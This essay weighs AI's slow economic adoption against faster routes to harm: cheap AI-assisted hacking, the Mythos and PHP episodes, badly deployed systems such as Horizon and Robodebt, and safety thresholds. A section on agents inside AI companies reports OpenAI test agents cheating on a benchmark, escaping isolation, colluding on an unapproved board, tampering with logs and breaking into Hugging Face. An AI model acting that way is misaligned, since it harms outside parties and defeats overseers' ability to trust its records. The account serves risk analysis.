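The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies, such as electricity, cars and personal computers, spread slowly and unevenly. Because their forecasts are partly based on this history, they are not independent evidence that AI's economic impact will be slow.

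Karger and colleagues found that the experts they surveyed disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If that is right, better evidence on adoption would narrow the range of forecasts more than another benchmark would. However, their sample was small. They contacted 4,866 experts and used answers from 121.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 came to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI by 2040. The share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century", a level that includes electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The same survey suggests that experts underestimate how fast models improve. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete, with 80% reliability,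 software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### How to tell whether a forecast is wrong

The amount of work people do with AI is the most useful early sign of its economic impact. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes scenarios for 2030 in which AI is used for 4% of tasks (modest), 12% (substantial) or nearly a third (extreme). Aigazine reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%.

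If AI assists with 18% of work hours by 2030, as the panel forecasts, and Acemoglu's 27% figure for savings is right, productivity will rise by about 2.6% (0.18 × 0.27 × 0.535), four times his estimate for a whole decade. Even if firms realised only 40% of that, the gain would be 1%. His forecast will therefore look too low if AI assists with 10% of work hours by the end of 2028 and trials in ordinary firms still find savings near 27%. Aghion and Bunel's forecast will look too high if the share of hours is still around 5% by then, or if it grows but firms don't see the savings outside trials.

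These trials have to measure finished work and costs instead of relying on people's impressions, and they should include employers such as hospitals and councils.

Forecasters can check the delay by following firms from the day they commit to a project, including those that later give up. Firms that started in January 2026 will reach 31 months in August 2028. If most have covered their costs well before then, forecasters should stop using ERP's timetable. If most have still seen no benefit by then, even the 31-month column in the example was too optimistic.

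National productivity figures can test only the largest forecasts this soon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Even the extra 0.68 percentage points a year that Aghion and Bunel estimate would be hard to attribute to AI within three years. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is easier to reject, because growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. But their scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so ordinary growth next year would not count against any of them.

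## Does the gap between capability and use make AI less dangerous?

Even if AI takes years to raise profits, it could become dangerous sooner, because harm doesn't always depend on the slow work that savings require, such as cleaning data and retraining staff. Hackers who misuse AI can skip most of that work. AI developers have already done much of it, so their own agents can cause harm now. Ordinary organisations can do harm by installing a system badly, even if they gain nothing from it.

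### Why attackers need less from AI

An employer needs a system to work nearly every time, so a payroll program that pays only 5% of staff correctly is useless. But a hacker whose attacks succeed 5% of the time can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

Attackers can also profit from a much lower success rate than legitimate clients can. In the earlier Remote Labor Index example, a client who spent $150 on each attempt needed a 25% success rate to break even. A criminal who spends the same amount and collects a $100,000 ransom from each success breaks even at 0.15%.

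However, a failed attempt may alert the victim, and a spy who has to stay hidden may get only one try. Attempts are also often not independent. If a hundred criminals copy the same faulty program, all of them will probably fail.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for a general release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this a "differential access program". Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger.

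Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on two separate skills, finding flaws in software and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a known flaw). The improvement in writing exploits was clear. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

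The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding them had also risen sharply, with Anthropic offering up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. At curl, a code library that experts and AI tools had already checked many times, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

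*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model improved most on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI reports that it got all the way through one simulated network in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. No employer would accept a payroll system that failed seven times in ten, but an attacker with ten independent tries at the same odds would have a 97% chance of getting through at least once.

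Some tests of dangerous abilities count one success in several attempts as a pass. OpenAI gives a model credit for a simulated network if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass such a test 56% of the time. This rule is sensible for judging danger, but it is a poor guide to a model's value to an employer.

A simulated network may still be easier to attack than a real one. According to Quinn, a journalist who covered the British tests, the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Benchmark scores may therefore also overstate how much AI helps attackers, though attackers can manage with much less help.

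### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web, released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server. The flaws had been in the software for years before researchers found them with AI, and the details became public before the fixes were ready. Banks, airlines, railways and tax offices from Tokyo to Helsinki shut down services as a precaution, according to *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026).

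By the next day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Officials can miss a break-in, but these reports suggest that the attempts were far from independent. If a million attempts had each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of success, about ten would be expected to work, and the chance of none working would be less than 0.01%.

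The attempts probably all failed because the exploits worked in tests but not in regular use. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, reports that dozens of experts thought most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

By 26 October one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoy servers he had made easy to attack. Security firms had seen no mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

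Attackers who adapted their tools to particular targets did better. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Dream says it uncovered and attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers listed about 19,000 firewalls, devices that control what enters a network, and narrowed the list to 240 by country and software version. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, within three days of the fix. Dream also found signs that they had used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

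If the attackers tried all 240 firewalls, their attack succeeded on only 24, or one in ten. It was still worthwhile, because two of those 24 appeared to belong to an organisation connected with the US government, and the attackers then concentrated on those two. They had to do some of the work of a software rollout, because they adapted their program to one type of firewall. But they could ignore every target it did not fit, whereas a council that installs a payroll system has to pay all its staff. This account comes mainly from one security firm, and the US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on it.

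On 30 October, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that no site running WordPress, the popular website software, had been compromised. The feared mass attacks had not appeared by then. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been an emergency or an overreaction. The quick shutdowns and repairs may have prevented some attacks, so the lack of a disaster doesn't prove that the alarm was false.

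It also doesn't show that attackers are usually slow. When WordPress fixed a different flaw on 17 July, the first probes arrived the next morning and mass exploitation followed within 48 hours, according to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* (2026). ELLIO sells security services, but it recorded the attacks on its own decoys. The difference in speed probably comes from how much each attack needed adapting. If one program works on thousands of sites, attackers can use it almost immediately.

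### Does slow adoption give defenders time?

Slow adoption can reduce danger because an AI agent cannot misdirect payments at a hospital that has not given it access to the accounts. If hospitals take ten years to grant that access, developers and regulators have ten years to learn from smaller accidents elsewhere. A restricted release is meant to create a similar delay for hackers by letting defenders use a model first.

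That delay helps only if defenders use it, and most defenders are ordinary organisations with old systems and overworked staff. Two weeks after the PHP fixes came out, nearly 30 million servers still did not have them, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Kaspersky sells protection, and some of those servers may have been hard to attack or of little value to attackers. But hackers also exploit much older flaws. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), a joint warning from agencies in several countries, lists eight flaws that the hackers were exploiting, dating from 2014 to 2023. Many organisations have surely fixed these flaws, but enough have not that hackers keep trying them.

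AI can speed up the search for flaws much more than their repair. Someone still has to write the fix, and each organisation has to check that it doesn't break anything else and find a time to install it. An agent may help with the checking, but a hospital that doesn't know which of its machines run PHP has the same problem as a manufacturer with bad stock records.

Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix. The hospital is at risk for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital changes nothing, that period grows to 28 days. If AI also halves the hospital's time to 15 days, the hospital is at risk for 13 days, slightly longer than before either side used AI. To get back to 10 days, it would have to install the fix within 12 days.

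This is why Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, repairs would have to be much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The events of October did not settle whether this forecast is right, because the PHP attacks turned out to need so much adaptation.

But defence doesn't always require every organisation to act for itself. The security firm CrowdSec released a filter that blocked the PHP attacks nearly four hours before the official fix. By the end of that week, its sensors had blocked such attacks at 771 organisations in 73 countries, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). A supplier that protects many customers can do in an afternoon what would take those customers weeks. Hosting companies and browser makers can do the same for their own users. The shutdowns also show that banks and governments can act within hours when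 frightened enough, although their customers lose the service in the meantime.

The delay therefore helps most where a few suppliers can make the repair for everyone, and least with equipment that its owners have forgotten or its makers no longer support. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, they are likely to benefit from it later and stay open to attack for longer.

### Agents inside the companies that build them

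An AI model can misbehave and do harm while only its developer is using it, and slow adoption by hospitals and councils wouldn't prevent that harm. AI companies are among the fastest adopters of their own products, and they run models that nobody outside can use yet.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and published their findings in August. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in computing environments that should have kept each agent isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then worked together for several days to get the scoring system to accept the cheating,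 and tried to tamper with logs.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They were not set on harming Hugging Face, but they broke into the company, which had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test.

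The test may have made this behaviour more likely. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit 898 real flaws, but Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's creators think only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the required way. An agent with an impossible task can improve its score only by cheating. An agent in an office could face a similar choice if a manager gave it a target it could not honestly meet.

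The agents in this episode already had computers, tools and a task, so they could act without a slow rollout. They didn't need to persuade a finance director or retrain warehouse staff, and unlike the consultants with Lotus Notes, they readily shared what they learned.

The investigation has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident. They could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it. According to noze, about 7% of the transcripts they examined had been falsified, which makes it harder to rely on an agent's own record of what it did. The findings are good evidence that agents can behave like this, but they don't show how often it happens.

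The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic had described similar incidents, in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Most of these incidents probably did little damage. But a company that runs thousands of agents at once will see even rare behaviour fairly often. If one agent in 10,000 does something harmful each day, a company running 5,000 agents should expect a harmful incident about every two days.

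### Harm from software that works badly

An organisation can also do harm by installing a system and trusting it too much. This takes little capability, as two older government systems without modern AI show.

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. Horizon handled most transactions correctly, but faults sometimes caused it to show a shortfall where no money was missing. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and demanded that subpostmasters make up the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and some of them went to prison. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to overturn most of the convictions.

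A system with a low error rate can still ruin many people. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches, and each year its system falsely reports a serious shortfall at one in 200 of them. The system is right about 99.5% of branches, but fifty innocent people a year have to account for money that was never missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could hardly find such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held the records.

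Australia's Robodebt scheme was even simpler. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people who had claimed too much in benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total, so the system divided the total by 26.

For example, a worker might earn A$26,000 from July to December, lose her job, and claim benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, and flags A$13,000 as undeclared income. She then has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing.

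The government demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way, and later admitted that it had no legal basis for debts calculated by averaging. It had to repay what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. The scheme cost the government more than it saved, so its deployed value was negative even before counting the harm to the people the government accused.

A more capable system might have noticed that dividing by 26 made no sense for someone who worked half the year, but officials already had this information, because government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. As in Birmingham and in Canada's Phoenix payroll project, the people in charge went ahead despite a warning.

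AI could make this kind of harm more or less likely. A model could read a claimant's payslips and find the mistake before anyone sent a letter. It could also write a fluent explanation of a debt that doesn't exist, which would be harder to challenge than a bare number. People check a system less once it is usually right, so more mistakes may get through even if the model makes fewer. For example, if a model's errors fall from 100 to 50 but the share reviewers catch falls from 80% to 40%, the number they miss rises from 20 to 30.

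Slow adoption limits this harm, because a system can't lead to accusations against anyone until it is used. Adopting a system badly increases the harm, so an organisation that rushes one into use to meet a savings target may produce little value and a lot of harm.

### What safety thresholds should measure

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if their models become dangerous. These frameworks usually define their thresholds by capability. For example, a developer might promise stronger protection once a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, whether or not anyone has tried to use it that way.

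There are good reasons to start with capability when assessing danger. Developers can test it before a release, while they can still change the model or hold it back. They can learn how people misuse the model only after release, which may be too late, especially if anyone can download it and run it privately. Average use is also a poor guide to danger, because a model that most customers use to tidy their emails can still help the one customer who wants to attack a hospital.

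However, much of the risk depends on factors other than capability. The same exploit is far more dangerous when 30 million servers are unpatched than when 300,000 are. A model that can break out of its test environment is more dangerous at a company that doesn't read its logs. A capability threshold would not have caught Robodebt, because its income averaging required only division.

The case for also measuring exposure and safeguards is that they vary independently of capability and people can often change them faster. Exposure is how many people or systems a failure could reach. Safeguards include limits on who may use a model, barriers around its test environment, and ways for people to challenge its decisions.

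| Source of harm | Does it require an organisation to adopt AI well? | What to measure besides capability |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | No, although they may have to adapt an attack to its target | How many systems lack a fix, and how quickly owners install it |
| Agents inside AI companies | The developer has already adopted it | What the agents can reach, and how soon staff notice misuse |
| Bad deployment | No, and adopting it badly makes the harm worse | How many people a decision affects, and how often appeals succeed |

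Some of these measurements already exist. Security firms count unpatched servers, and the EnterpriseVal method includes a score for possible harm. Incidents at AI companies are harder to count from outside. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log them systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

Adding these measures carries a risk, because a developer that wants to release a dangerous model could argue that few people will use it or that its safeguards are strong. Exposure can also rise suddenly if someone steals the model or a popular product starts to include it, while a hospital's ability to repair its systems improves over years. It seems safer to add precautions when exposure is high or safeguards are weak than to waive the precautions a model's capability calls for because exposure is low.

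OpenAI's agents were taking a test of dangerous capability when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer therefore also has to secure the test environment before measuring such a capability, because the model may have it.
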